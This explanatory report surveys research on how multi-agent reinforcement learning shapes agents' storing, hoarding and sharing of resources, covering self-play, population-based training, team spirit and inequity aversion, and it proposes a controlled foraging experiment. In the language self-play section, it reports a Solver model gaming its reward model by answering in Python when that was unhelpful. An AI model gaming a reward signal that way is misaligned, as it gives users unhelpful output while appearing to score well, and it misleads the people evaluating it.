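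In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026), agents share a field where they can gather wild food or cultivate a richer crop by carrying water and clearing weeds. Small groups learned to farm when wild food was scarce and the discount factor, γ, was 0.999. At that value, a harvest ten seasons away counts for 77% as much as one now, compared with 8% at γ = 0.99. In larger populations, agents that ate the crop without helping to grow it undermined farming unless agents could pass on what they had learned. Agents can also carry seeds, so an experimenter could test whether rivals make them hoard seeds instead of sowing them.

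### Foragers that evolved in company

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let foragers evolve in a large world that never reset. The simulation started with 330 agents on a grid of 80,000 cells and ran for a million steps. No agent received a reward. An agent that kept its energy high enough for long enough produced a slightly altered copy of itself in the same cell, and one that went without energy for too long died. Food spread mainly from existing food, so a forager could use up the food around it.

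These foragers could store little energy. Each item of food added 1 unit, up to a maximum of 3, and an agent used 0.025 units per step, so a full reserve lasted 120 steps. But an agent could also stay beside a patch of food and leave it uneaten while it spread, and some foragers did this by the end of the simulation. Others travelled long distances and ate whatever they came across.

Hamon and colleagues took 50 foragers from the end of the run and tested each alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. They divided the test into 20-step periods and measured how often the agent ate in the periods when it could see food. Nine of the 50 ate significantly less often when food was abundant than when it was scarce. Hamon and colleagues call these sustainable foragers.

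Hamon and colleagues then let the foragers reproduce in the world with abundant food, so that newcomers appeared after 20 steps. Average consumption per agent rose significantly. After an initial burst of eating, the agents slowed down, spread out and often stayed near food without eating it. The researchers conclude that the sustainable foragers became greedier under pressure from others, but they averaged consumption across the tests of all 50 foragers and did not report the nine sustainable ones separately. Their account of the later slowdown comes from watching the agents, and they give no figure for it.

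The newcomers were also the foragers' own offspring. A forager that leaves food for its offspring can help its lineage survive, so it has less reason to race them than to race strangers. Hamon and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it for future work.

Food apparently did not regrow in these small test worlds. If so, foragers gained no future food by leaving some uneaten, and their restraint was probably a habit from the world in which they had evolved. Restraint would then have outlasted the conditions that produced it. It would be just as useful to know whether hoarding can do the same.

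The result also depends heavily on a single run. In three of the five runs, the population or its food supply collapsed after several generations, and Hamon and colleagues analysed one of the two surviving runs in detail. In the other surviving run, foragers stripped nearly the whole map, and most lived by travelling between isolated pieces of food that appeared at random. Sustainable foragers were rare except for brief periods.

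### What else changes when rivals arrive

In the orchard used by Perolat and colleagues, the lone agent had a smaller map than the group of twelve. This was sensible because the larger map was designed so that a single agent could not eat all the apples. If a lone agent had left apples uneaten on that map, the result would not have shown whether it had learned restraint or was too slow to eat them. But the two maps differed in the amount of food as well as the number of agents. A fair comparison needs equal food per agent and a lone agent that can deplete its share.

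Even with equal shares, an empty orchard does not prove that agents learned to be greedier. An agent that eats from a patch only when it sees at least four apples will always leave three when it is alone. But if four copies of it reach a patch of four apples and each eats one at the same moment, they empty it. The rule is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the number of agents. To find out whether training changed the rule, an experimenter would have to compare the policies in the same situation.

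Scarcity can also make agents seem less acquisitive. In *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), a survival game in which agents gather food, water and materials, collection rates consistently fell as the number of agents grew. The paper attributes this partly to competition for resources. The lower rates, like the smaller catch per user in the fishing game, don't mean that the agents had become less inclined to accumulate resources.

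Learning is also harder in a group, because the other agents keep changing. Agents may also fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. Willis and colleagues gave seven agents what amounted to a shared reward, and together they still collected less than one agent trained alone. All seven would have been better off if one had harvested and the other six had done nothing. A conflict of interest can't explain that gap, so part of the difference between lone agents and groups must have another cause.

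The evolved foragers all came from a world full of other foragers. The test in which newcomers appeared changed a forager's company only at evaluation, so it can show whether a forager responds to others but not whether it needed them to acquire its habits.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, show how to separate these effects. In their model, 448 producers and 192 consumers move around a ring of 64 patches. Both types use a resource that only the producers make, and both do worse on crowded patches. After training, Zhang and Zhao froze the agents' policies and changed their partners. They measured how tightly the producers clustered, on a scale where random placement scores about 1.

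| Consumers during the producers' training | Consumers during the test | Clustering of producers |
|---|---|---|
| Moved at random | Moved at random | 24.7 |
| Learned at the same rate | Moved at random | 11.0 |
| Learned at the same rate | Used their learned policies | 7.9 |

The first two groups of producers were tested in the same company, so the difference of 13.7 between them comes from their training. Changing the company during the test made a difference of only 3.1. Both figures are averages over ten training runs. The experiment is about where agents move, and the agents can't store anything, but the same method would work for foragers that can store food.

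### The missing control

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined equal resources per agent, stores that rivals can raid and a yoked control. Willis and colleagues come closest by training different numbers of agents on the same map. A full experiment could build on their work and on Zhang and Zhao's method for testing policies alongside different agents.

It would start with twelve equal fields, each able to feed one forager but small enough for a single forager to ruin. Every forager would have a granary and earn reward only from its own meals. As in the solitary saving problem, the reward and the discount factor would have to make storing worthwhile, or even a perfect learner might store nothing.

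The experimenter would then train foragers under five conditions.

| Training condition | What the forager faces |
|---|---|
| Fenced | One field, with nobody else in it |
| Steady loss | All twelve fields, with losses of a constant size that match rivals' average takings |
| Yoked | All twelve fields, with losses recorded from a run with rivals |
| Frozen rivals | All twelve fields and eleven trained foragers that no longer learn |
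| Learning rivals | All twelve fields and eleven foragers that learn at the same time |

The last four conditions use the same ground, so map size cannot explain any differences between them. Recorded losses are irregular but have the same average as steady losses. Frozen rivals can also respond to the forager, for example by avoiding a guarded granary. Learning rivals can change their methods as the forager changes its own. Comparing neighbouring rows would therefore show whether irregular losses, rivals' responses or rivals' changing methods make a difference.

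How much a lone forager takes can depend on whether a recording of its rival stores amounts or shares. In the earlier example of two foragers sharing 12 units of grain, a recording of the amounts the rival took led the lone forager to take less than it had with a live rival. If the recording instead removes the share the rival took, which was a third of the field in the first season and half of what remained in the second, the lone forager does best to take 4 units and then 2, as it did with a live rival. Running both versions would show how much of any difference arises because live rivals take more when there is more to take. Recording shares also prevents the recorded losses from exceeding what the forager holds.

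Next, the experimenter would vary whether others can raid the granary. In the steady-loss and yoked conditions, this would mean applying losses to the granary as well as the field. A fenced forager has no raiders, so there would be nine combinations. If foragers store because rivals strip the field, they should store most when rivals can reach the field but not the granary. If they store whenever rivals are nearby, whether or not it helps, they will keep filling granaries that thieves regularly empty.

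Each combination would need many training runs. Twelve foragers trained together do not count as twelve separate results, because each one's behaviour affects what the others learn. Three failures in five runs, as in the evolving population, are compatible with an underlying failure rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Twelve failures in twenty runs would narrow that range to about 36% to 81%. Nine combinations with twenty runs each would require 180 runs. This may be feasible in a simple world, given that Hamon and colleagues simulated hundreds of evolving foragers for a million steps in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

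Finally, the experimenter would freeze every policy and test it alone and with others, under both reliable and unreliable harvests. They would record the share of standing grain each forager takes, how much it stores, how long it leaves the store unused and how much effort it spends keeping others away. They would also compare each store with the best amount for the conditions in which the forager trained. Finding that amount is an ordinary single-agent problem in the first four conditions. For the fifth, the experimenter could freeze the other foragers at the end of training and search for the best response to them.

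The competing explanations predict different results.

| Hypothesis | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Rivals matter only because they leave less food on average | Steady losses produce as much storing as recorded losses or live rivals |
| Uncertain losses are enough | Yoked foragers store more than those with steady losses, and about as much as those with rivals |
| Rivals must respond to the agent | Storing or guarding increases with frozen rivals, by more than shares recorded from those rivals can explain |
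| Rivals must also keep learning | Storing or guarding increases further when the rivals learn, even after allowing for any change in what they take |
| Competition leaves a lasting tendency | Foragers trained with rivals keep storing more than those trained alone, even when both are alone and harvests are reliable |

More than one of these hypotheses could be true. Uncertain losses might be enough to teach a forager to store, while only rivals that learn teach it to guard its store. Testing the last hypothesis also requires checking whether foragers recognise that conditions have changed. A forager that has never been alone may keep storing at first because it cannot tell that its rivals have gone. If it soon stops when trained further without rivals, competition has left it with a policy suited to the old world. If it keeps storing through many reliable harvests, even though it eats less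 as a result, the case is stronger that competition taught it to accumulate for its own sake.

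## How do self-play and population-based training bias what agents learn about resources?

The proposed foraging experiment would reward each agent only for the food it eats, whereas much of the best-known competitive training usually rewards agents for winning and penalizes them for losing. What agents learn also depends on how their opponents are chosen and how successful policies are copied. Such training could make an agent more or less acquisitive for reasons that have little to do with rivals eating its food.

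### Self-play step by step

Self-play repeats a short cycle:

1. Copy the agent's current policy, or load an earlier version of it, to act as the opponent.
2. Play the game.
3. Adjust the agent's policy to make the actions that led to high returns more likely.
4. Go back to the first step with the adjusted policy.

The choice of opponent affects what an agent learns even if the reward counts only the agent's own meals. A forager that learns to raid granaries soon meets an opponent that raids just as well, so its own store becomes less safe. In the two-period saving example, storing stopped being worthwhile once a thief took the store a quarter of the time. But when nobody stores grain, raiders find nothing, and a forager that eats its harvest does better than one that spends time searching. Once the raiders have gone, storing becomes worthwhile again, so each of the three policies beats one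 of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that self-play can chase such cycles indefinitely without making progress. Whether the forager ended up storing grain would then depend on when training stopped. One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against an even mixture of all its earlier policies. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. Foragers rewarded for their own meals are not playing a zero-sum game, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

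### What population-based training copies

Because population-based training replaces low scorers with altered copies of better performers, the period over which it measures scores can matter as much as the discount factor. For example, suppose two foragers each harvest 10 units in autumn and 2 in winter, and their reward each season is the logarithm of what they eat. One eats each harvest in full, while the other eats 7 units in autumn and saves 3 for winter. The first scores higher if they are compared after autumn, but the second scores higher over both seasons.

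| Forager | Score after autumn | Score after the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Eats 10, then 2 | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Eats 7, then 5 | 1.95 | 3.56 |

If the comparison happens after autumn, the procedure overwrites the better policy with the worse one. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes a similar problem with the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep this rate high for much of training. Population-based training copies whatever scores well at the moment, and its networks can end up performing worse.

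Copying the top scorer also favours policies with variable results. Suppose ten foragers store grain and score 6 every year, while ten others store nothing and score either 10 or 1 with equal chance, averaging 5.5. If their harvests are independent, the top scorer in any year will almost certainly be a forager who stores nothing, because a forager who stores grain comes first only when all ten of the others have bad harvests. Copying the member with the highest recorded score could therefore spread the worse policy. Jaderberg and colleagues give this way of copying as an option in their 2017 paper on the method. Averaging each forager's score over many years would largely solve the problem.

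Both problems make agents less likely to learn to store resources, and both could arise on separate private farms. Population-based training also copies whole networks, including habits that didn't improve the score. If a forager harvested unusually well but also had a useless habit of filling its granary, its copies would inherit both, at least until further training removed the habit.

### Winning by leaving the rival with less

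Games such as chess and Go have a relative payoff built in, though self-play does not require one. Such a payoff can lead an agent to choose less food for itself. If action A gives the agent 3 units and its rival 5, and action B gives it 2 units and its rival none, the agent will choose B because B puts it ahead of its rival.

| What the agent's score counts | Score for A | Score for B | Better action |
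|---|---|---|---|
| Its own food | 3 | 2 | A |
| Rank: 1 for having more, −1 for having less | −1 | 1 | B |
| Its own food minus its rival's | −2 | 2 | B |
| Both agents' food | 8 | 2 | A |

An agent trained on rank learns to choose B, even though B leaves it with less food. It can therefore learn to deny food to others without valuing food of its own.

Even a small concern with relative standing can lead an agent to give up food to deny a rival more. If the agent's score is its own food minus w times its rival's, A is worth 3 − 5w and B is worth 2, so B is better whenever w is above 0.2. If the score is instead the agent's food minus the average food of n rivals, and B harms only one of them, B lowers that average by 5/n and the agent's own food by 1. B is then better only when there are fewer than five rivals, so the incentive to deny food is strongest in a two-player contest. In a larger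 contest where only first place counts, harming the closest competitor may still help the agent.

A relative payoff, which scores an agent on the difference between its own payoff and its rival's, can also lead the agent to stockpile resources. Suppose a well-fed agent finds a sack of grain it cannot use, and a hungry rival would gain 4 from eating it. Taking the sack is worth 4 to the agent, even if the grain then rots. This would look like hoarding in a log of the agent's holdings, but an experimenter could check the motive by letting the agent burn grain as easily as store it. If it burned the grain as often as it stored it, denying food to the rival would explain the behaviour.

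If rivals can eat from the store, a relative payoff instead discourages storing. This is why the share an owner had to recover rose from 20% to 36% in the earlier hoarding example.

### Locking things away in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example of self-play with movable objects. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and two ramps. At each step after a preparation period, the hiders earned 1 if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but they earned nothing for doing so. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

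| Episodes of training (approximate) | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Early training | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp on to a box and ride it to the shelter |
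| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Hiders that locked up every box were keeping useful tools from the seekers, even though they looked acquisitive. Teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider because they divided the work. But the hiders gained nothing from holding the spare boxes and ramps. If these objects had disappeared from the arena, the hiders would have been just as safe, whereas a forager whose granary disappeared would have less to eat.

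The same paper describes a game in which seekers gained 3 points and hiders lost 3 for each food pellet the seekers collected. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation period, when the seekers could not move, and walled them in with boxes. The hiders could not profit from the food in any other way, so the result matches the choice of action B.

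In two other versions, hiders could earn points from food while they were out of sight, and they learned to build shelters around it. They enclosed the whole area where food could appear when it was a square a fifth as wide as the arena, but when the square was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. They had no way to store food, so at most they were defending a feeding area.

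Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same world to be curious by rewarding them for reaching states they had rarely visited. When the reward counted only the boxes' positions, a lone agent moved the boxes a lot. Box movement fell substantially when the reward also counted the boxes' rotation and speed, or when it counted everything that one to three agents could observe. Competition gave agents reasons to use objects without anyone specifying which features of the world were interesting. This supports the view of Leibo, Hughes and colleagues that rivals keep setting one another new problems.

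However, the curious agents had no opponents and also had a different reward. They had no reason to build a shelter, which a storm or a camera sweeping the arena at random could have given them. The comparison shows that hide-and-seek was a better source of experience than these forms of curiosity, but an agent might learn many of the same skills from a solitary task that required shelter.

An opponent was also not enough by itself, because opponents could create new problems only in a sufficiently rich environment. With one hider and one seeker, Baker and colleagues observed all six stages in arenas with randomly placed walls, but only two in arenas without walls.

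Baker and colleagues tested what the agents had learned in general by giving them five new tasks, including remembering where they had started and building a shelter around an object. Earlier training in hide-and-seek helped on three of the five. Agents with that training learned shelter building slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had built forts during hide-and-seek. A habit of locking objects away may therefore not carry over to other situations. None of the five tasks measured whether agents locked up objects they did not need.

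### A taste for flags

Training can also change what an agent finds rewarding. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained to play Capture the Flag in teams of two. A team scores by carrying the opponents' flag back to its own base, but only if its own flag is there. A player who holds the opponents' flag therefore stops them from scoring.

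An agent rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, because a win or loss after thousands of actions gave it too little guidance. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and started each agent with different values for these rewards. The agents used reinforcement learning to maximize their internal reward between changes to these values.

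The population-based procedure then used match results to estimate which agents would beat which others. A weaker agent copied a stronger one's policy, settings and internal rewards. Each copied value had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by 20% at random. The agent then played at least 1,000 more games before it could change again.

Population-based training could increase agents' internal rewards for intermediate gains. If agents that receive a large reward for picking up flags tend to win, the procedure copies that reward into more agents, which then learn to pick up flags even when doing so does not help them win. It could also increase a forager's internal reward for holding grain. In the earlier saving problem, a reward of 0.01 points per stored unit was enough to make a solitary agent save without limit, so a reward that increased during competition could continue to drive accumulation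 after the competitors were gone.

The flag experiment shows that such preferences can also weaken. Early in training, the agents had a large internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag. That reward later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Selection shifted the agents' rewards from an intermediate gain towards stopping the other team.

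Jaderberg and colleagues also tested pairs of agents at collecting flags on maps with no opponents. Some of these agents had trained only on this task. The table shows the average number of flags per match for two types of neural network.

| Network | Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler | Self-play against opponents, fixed rewards | 9 |
| Simpler | Population with opponents, fixed rewards | 14 |
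| Simpler | Population with opponents, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Simpler | No opponents | 30 |
| Full | Population with opponents, evolved rewards | 37 |
| Full | No opponents | 44 |

Agents with evolved rewards collected more flags than those with fixed rewards, even when there were no opponents. But with either network, the agents trained without opponents collected the most, so agents can learn to collect without rivals. These results are not evidence of acquisitiveness, because every flag was part of the task. A better test would be to train a new agent alone, using internal rewards that had evolved in competition, and see whether it gathered things it did not need.

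### Rushing and growing in StarCraft

StarCraft II is a war game in which players use workers to gather resources, which they spend on more workers, buildings or fighting units. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a league of agents that trained against one another for 14 days. Early in the league, the agents favoured quick, risky attacks. As training continued, they abandoned these for other strategies, such as building more workers to strengthen their economies, or sacrificing two units to disrupt an opponent's workers. Competition therefore favoured spending resources immediately at some times, and investing them or denying them to opponents at others.

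The best policy depends on how soon opponents can attack, so growth becomes more worthwhile as agents get better at stopping early attacks. Suppose a worker costs 50 units and gathers one unit per second, so it recovers its cost after 50 seconds. A player that expects an attack after 40 seconds should spend the 50 units on defence instead. If the player can hold out for 200 seconds, the worker brings in 200 units.

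Neither strategy is hoarding. Resources unspent at the end of a match do not count towards winning, so an agent has reason to hold them only while saving for a purchase. Workers produce more resources, but an agent that keeps adding workers after they stop improving its chances of winning would be accumulating more than it needs.

Factors other than competition also influenced these choices. The agents began by imitating human games, so they had already learned how people manage an economy. Researchers also gave some agents objectives, such as building more of a particular unit. In the later version of AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues penalised agents whose choices differed from those of a policy learned from human games.

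The later league also shows how the choice of opponents can limit risky accumulation. Its main agents trained most often against the opponents most likely to beat them, and sometimes against one another. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league. If a main agent invested so heavily that it could not survive an early attack, an exploiter could learn to make that attack, and the main agent would have to learn to stop it.

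In a comparison by Vinyals and colleagues, agents trained by self-play alone achieved high ratings but were more likely to forget how to beat their earlier versions. Such an agent could stop preparing for early attacks after its recent copies stopped making them. Zhang and colleagues point out that using three types of agent makes training considerably more expensive. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because an agent's caution about investing may come from facing opponents that existed only to punish it.

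### More competitors on the same map

In hide-and-seek, Capture the Flag and StarCraft, one side wins at the other's expense. In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) instead rewarded each agent only for staying alive, with one point per step. Agents gathered food and water on a large map, starting with 32 units of each and using one unit of each per step. A forest square provided 5 units of food, then had a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each step, so it took 40 steps on average to regrow. One agent therefore needed about eight forest squares to feed itself, and 128 agents needed about a thousand.

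Suarez and colleagues describe survival as trivial for a single agent. They trained groups with a maximum size of 16, 32, 64 or 128, then put agents from different groups on the same map. Agents from larger groups always survived longer. On a fixed map, agents in larger groups also explored more, apparently because they were avoiding competition for food.

Exploring is another way to respond to rivals. A forager whose neighbours strip the nearest field can store grain, drive them away or find another field. When agents are rewarded only for surviving, finding another field may be the easiest choice, since harming a rival helps only if it frees up food or prevents an attack. In *Neural MMO*, agents could also gain from attacking, because each point of damage transferred one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker.

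The tournaments do not isolate the effect of group size, because the larger groups also contained more "species", meaning sets of agents that shared a policy. Groups of 16 had one species, while groups of 128 had eight. Agents from the larger groups might have done better because they met more competitors or because they met a greater variety of them. Suarez and colleagues varied group size and the number of species separately when they studied movement, and found that additional species tended to settle in different parts of the map.

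Suarez and colleagues trained agents with reserves that rivals could raid, which is rare in such experiments. They measured survival, movement and responses to other agents, but not how much food agents held. This would be simple to record, although a full reserve lasted only 32 steps.

A later version of the game, described in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023), includes gold, equipment and trade, so agents can accumulate more than food. The competition had 128 agents in 16 teams, which were ranked by a scoring rule. An experimenter could use this version to study accumulation, but would need to compare agents trained to raise their team's ranking with agents rewarded for their own survival. Without that comparison, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a team gathered gold only to stop rivals from using it to win.

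### Self-play for language models

Researchers also use self-play to train language models. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses multi-turn zero-sum games to try to improve a model's reasoning. In these games, making the opponent lose a point is worth as much as gaining one, as in the example where the agent's score was its own food minus its rival's. A model could learn both to reason better and to prefer outcomes that leave others worse off, so an experimenter would need to test for each separately.

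*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that is less like a game over resources. A single model writes instructions as the Challenger and responds to them as the Solver. A separate reward model scores the responses, and training rewards the Solver for high scores and the Challenger for low ones. For example, if scores average 0.3 for one instruction and 0.5 across all instructions, training makes the Challenger more likely to write instructions like that one.

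In some runs, this zero-sum contest eventually degenerated into nonsense. Often the Solver answered most instructions in Python code, even when this was plainly unhelpful, because the reward model scored such answers well. Kuba and colleagues then added a score for the quality of the whole exchange to both players' rewards. This meant the contest was no longer zero-sum, since both roles gained from a clear instruction and a useful answer. With this change, they found that training could continue more or less indefinitely.

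Kuba and colleagues tested the method on a small Llama model. They compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions.

| Training | Answers judged better than the original model's |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with existing instructions | 40.9% |
| Zero-sum self-play | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |

Kuba and colleagues assume that wins, ties and losses are equally likely when the original model is compared with itself, so its baseline win rate is one third. All three methods therefore improved the model by a similar amount. But the results do not show whether self-play changed how the model treats resources, because neither role had anything to take, store or keep from the other, and both experiments used AlpacaEval.

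A simple test is to offer a model the choice between actions A and B before and after zero-sum training, telling it each time that only its own food counts. If it chose A before training and B afterwards, it would have carried the relative payoff into a situation where it no longer applied. A second test is to give the model a surplus with no present or future use and record whether it keeps, uses up, gives away or destroys the surplus. The experimenter would also need a comparison model with the same amount of training on single-player puzzles, since any further training might change the answers. The same comparison would be useful for models fine-tuned to win customers in simulated markets.

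## When does training with others teach sharing?

A relative payoff gives an agent a reason to want others to eat less. Training can also do the opposite and reward an agent partly for what others eat. The simplest way is to mix each agent's own reward with the average for its team:

mixed reward = (1 − t) × own reward + t × team average.

The team average includes the agent's own reward. At t = 0, each agent earns reward only from its own meals. At t = 1, all teammates receive the same reward.

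### What a gift is worth

Suppose two foragers form a team, and giving away a sack costs the giver 4 and brings its partner 6. The team average rises by (6 − 4)/2 = 1, so the giver's mixed reward changes by

−4(1 − t) + 1 × t = 5t − 4.

Giving the sack away increases the forager's reward only when t is above 0.8. At t = 0.5 the forager keeps the sack, even though giving it away would raise the pair's total reward by 2. In a team of five, the same gift raises the average reward by only 0.4, so t must exceed about 0.91.

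The value of a gift also depends on how hungry each forager is. If reward is the logarithm of food eaten, a forager that can divide 10 units between itself and one partner does best by keeping a fraction 1 − t/2 of them. If the forager starts with 8 units and the partner with 2, it gives nothing at t = 0.3, half a unit at t = 0.5 and 3 units at t = 1.

Foragers need much less shared reward to stop stripping a field than to give grain away. In the earlier example of two foragers with granaries, a unit left standing grew to 1.5, which they shared equally, while a stored unit shrank to 0.9 and belonged to its owner. If grain is worth the same to both, leaving the unit gives each of them 0.75, whatever t is. Storing it gives the owner a mixed reward of 0.9 − 0.45t, which is below 0.75 once t exceeds a third. At t = 0.5, the foragers would leave grain in the field for each other but still refuse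 to give away what they had stored, so an experimenter who counted only gifts would miss the change.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI used this formula in 2018 and 2019 to train OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes fight, collect gold and try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls t "team spirit". The aim was to win as a team, which corresponds to t = 1. But sharing rewards makes it harder to tell whose actions earned them, so training began with a lower t.

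A second training run, called Rerun, started with a team spirit of 0.3. After 13 days the researchers raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to raise it to 1, as they had in the original run, but Rerun matched the original system's skill before they did.

In short comparison runs, heroes with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest at first. Those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and 0.5 did best at intermediate skill. The researchers expected 1 to be best late in training, but these runs covered only the early stages. The researchers measured skill at the game, not generosity. In a team of five, even 0.8 would be too low to justify the gift in the first example.

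The same reward also made the teams rivals. After mixing rewards within each team, the researchers subtracted the opposing team's average from every hero's reward. Early in a game, collecting 100 gold earned a hero 0.6 points before mixing. At a team spirit of 1, each of the five heroes on that team received 0.12 points and each opponent lost 0.12. Preventing an opponent from collecting 100 gold was therefore worth as much to a hero as having a teammate collect it.

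Heroes earned reward for gaining gold and kept that reward even if they later spent or lost the gold, so they had no direct incentive to hold it. Scripted rules also decided which items they bought, so the experiment can't show whether they would have hoarded gold if left to choose.

The Divine Rapier tested how the heroes coped with a possession that others could take, because it falls to the ground when its owner dies and either team can pick it up. When the heroes in Rerun began using Rapiers, their skill fell, but it did not fall in a repeat without the item. The original run had no such decline. The researchers suspect this was because they added Rapiers only after team spirit had reached 1, but they did not test this explanation.

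### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, kept each agent's own reward and added two penalties. For agent i among N agents, the adjusted reward is

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for being behind and the β term for being ahead, so Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt. Because agents eat at different times, the penalties use running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

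If the giver in the first example is at least 10 points ahead, its gift narrows the gap by 10 points, and the immediate drop in guilt outweighs the 4 points it loses once β is above 0.4. The experiments used a β of only 0.05, but a lead lasts in the running totals, so the agent is penalized for it again at each step. If 95% of each total carried over to the next step, a lead of one apple would reduce its reward by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point altogether, as much as the apple was worth.

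Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. In one of them, Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from its water supply, and everyone can eat the apples. Selfish agents failed to keep the water clean. When all five agents were trained with guilt, a penalty for earning more than others, two of them cleaned regularly and the group collected many more apples. Training them with envy, a penalty for earning less than others, did not help.

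In Harvest, an orchard much like that of Perolat and colleagues, envy helped a great deal and guilt only slightly. An agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. If one of the other four agents was 3 apples ahead, an envious agent with α = 5 lost 5 × 3/4 = 3.75 points at every step, so a fine was worth the 1 point. A single envious agent was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, but the fines took away a huge part of what the group gained.

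The timing of the penalties mattered. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward and does its harm later, whereas the envy and guilt penalties apply at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared.

One experiment tested giving directly, which few of the others do. Two agents were in separate rooms, only one of which had apples. The agent in that room could press a button that sent all its uneaten apples to the other room. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although they could only lose apples by doing so. In another version, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, even though they gained none.

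An aversion to inequality can teach an agent either to give away its own supply or to destroy someone else's. Guilty agents are also easy to exploit. In Cleanup, guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group felt it, because a selfish agent could eat while the others cleaned.

### A preferred division

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a preferred division of rewards, which psychologists call its social value orientation. They express a division as an angle:

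θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets the same as the others' average, and at 90° it gets nothing. The adjusted reward is

own reward − w × |preferred angle − observed angle|,

where w sets the strength of the preference. If an agent earns 8 and the others average 2, the angle is about 14°, which is 31° short of what an agent that prefers equality wants.

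McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five at a time, in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, where a patch of apples never recovers once it is empty. An equality score of 1 means everyone earned the same.

| Preferred angle | HarvestPatch: total reward | Equality | Cleanup: total reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° for all | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° for all | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
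| 90° for all | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniformly altruistic population did best in HarvestPatch, but a few agents ate most of the apples. Every agent preferred others to have the food, and that preference could be satisfied only if some agents ate it. An observer who saw only how much each agent ate might call those few greedy, though they had the same preferences as the others.

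McKee and colleagues conclude that varied populations learn more general policies and achieve better results for the typical agent. The design makes it hard to tell how much of this is due to variety, because no uniform population had a preferred angle of 75°. The two kinds of population shared only one average preferred angle, 45°. At that angle, the varied populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch and the uniform ones earned 666, a small difference given how widely results varied between runs. In Cleanup, both earned almost nothing.

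In one successful varied population playing HarvestPatch, agents with higher preferred angles were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. In a successful varied population playing Cleanup, such agents cleared more waste. These preferences produced restraint in the first game and work for the group in the second. Neither game lets agents store food, so these results are not evidence about hoarding.

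### Depending less on a partner

Teammates who share everything can also come to depend too much on one another. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure a partner's power over an agent as the amount by which the partner could reduce the agent's expected return by changing one action. (This is a different measure from POWER.) Their agents maximise

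task reward − λ × power that others hold over the agent,

added up over time.

Suppose a forager can get 3 from a common granary that its partner could ruin, or 2 from a private one that its partner can't reach. The common granary is worth 3 − 3λ, so the forager should choose the private one when λ is above a third. One of Li and Dennis's small test games has the same payoffs.

The main experiment used a version of Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. Each agent had a distant private pot, and both could reach a closer pot in the middle. If one agent used the middle pot, the pair could make nine soups in an episode, but the other agent could spoil a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both used their private pots, they could make eight.

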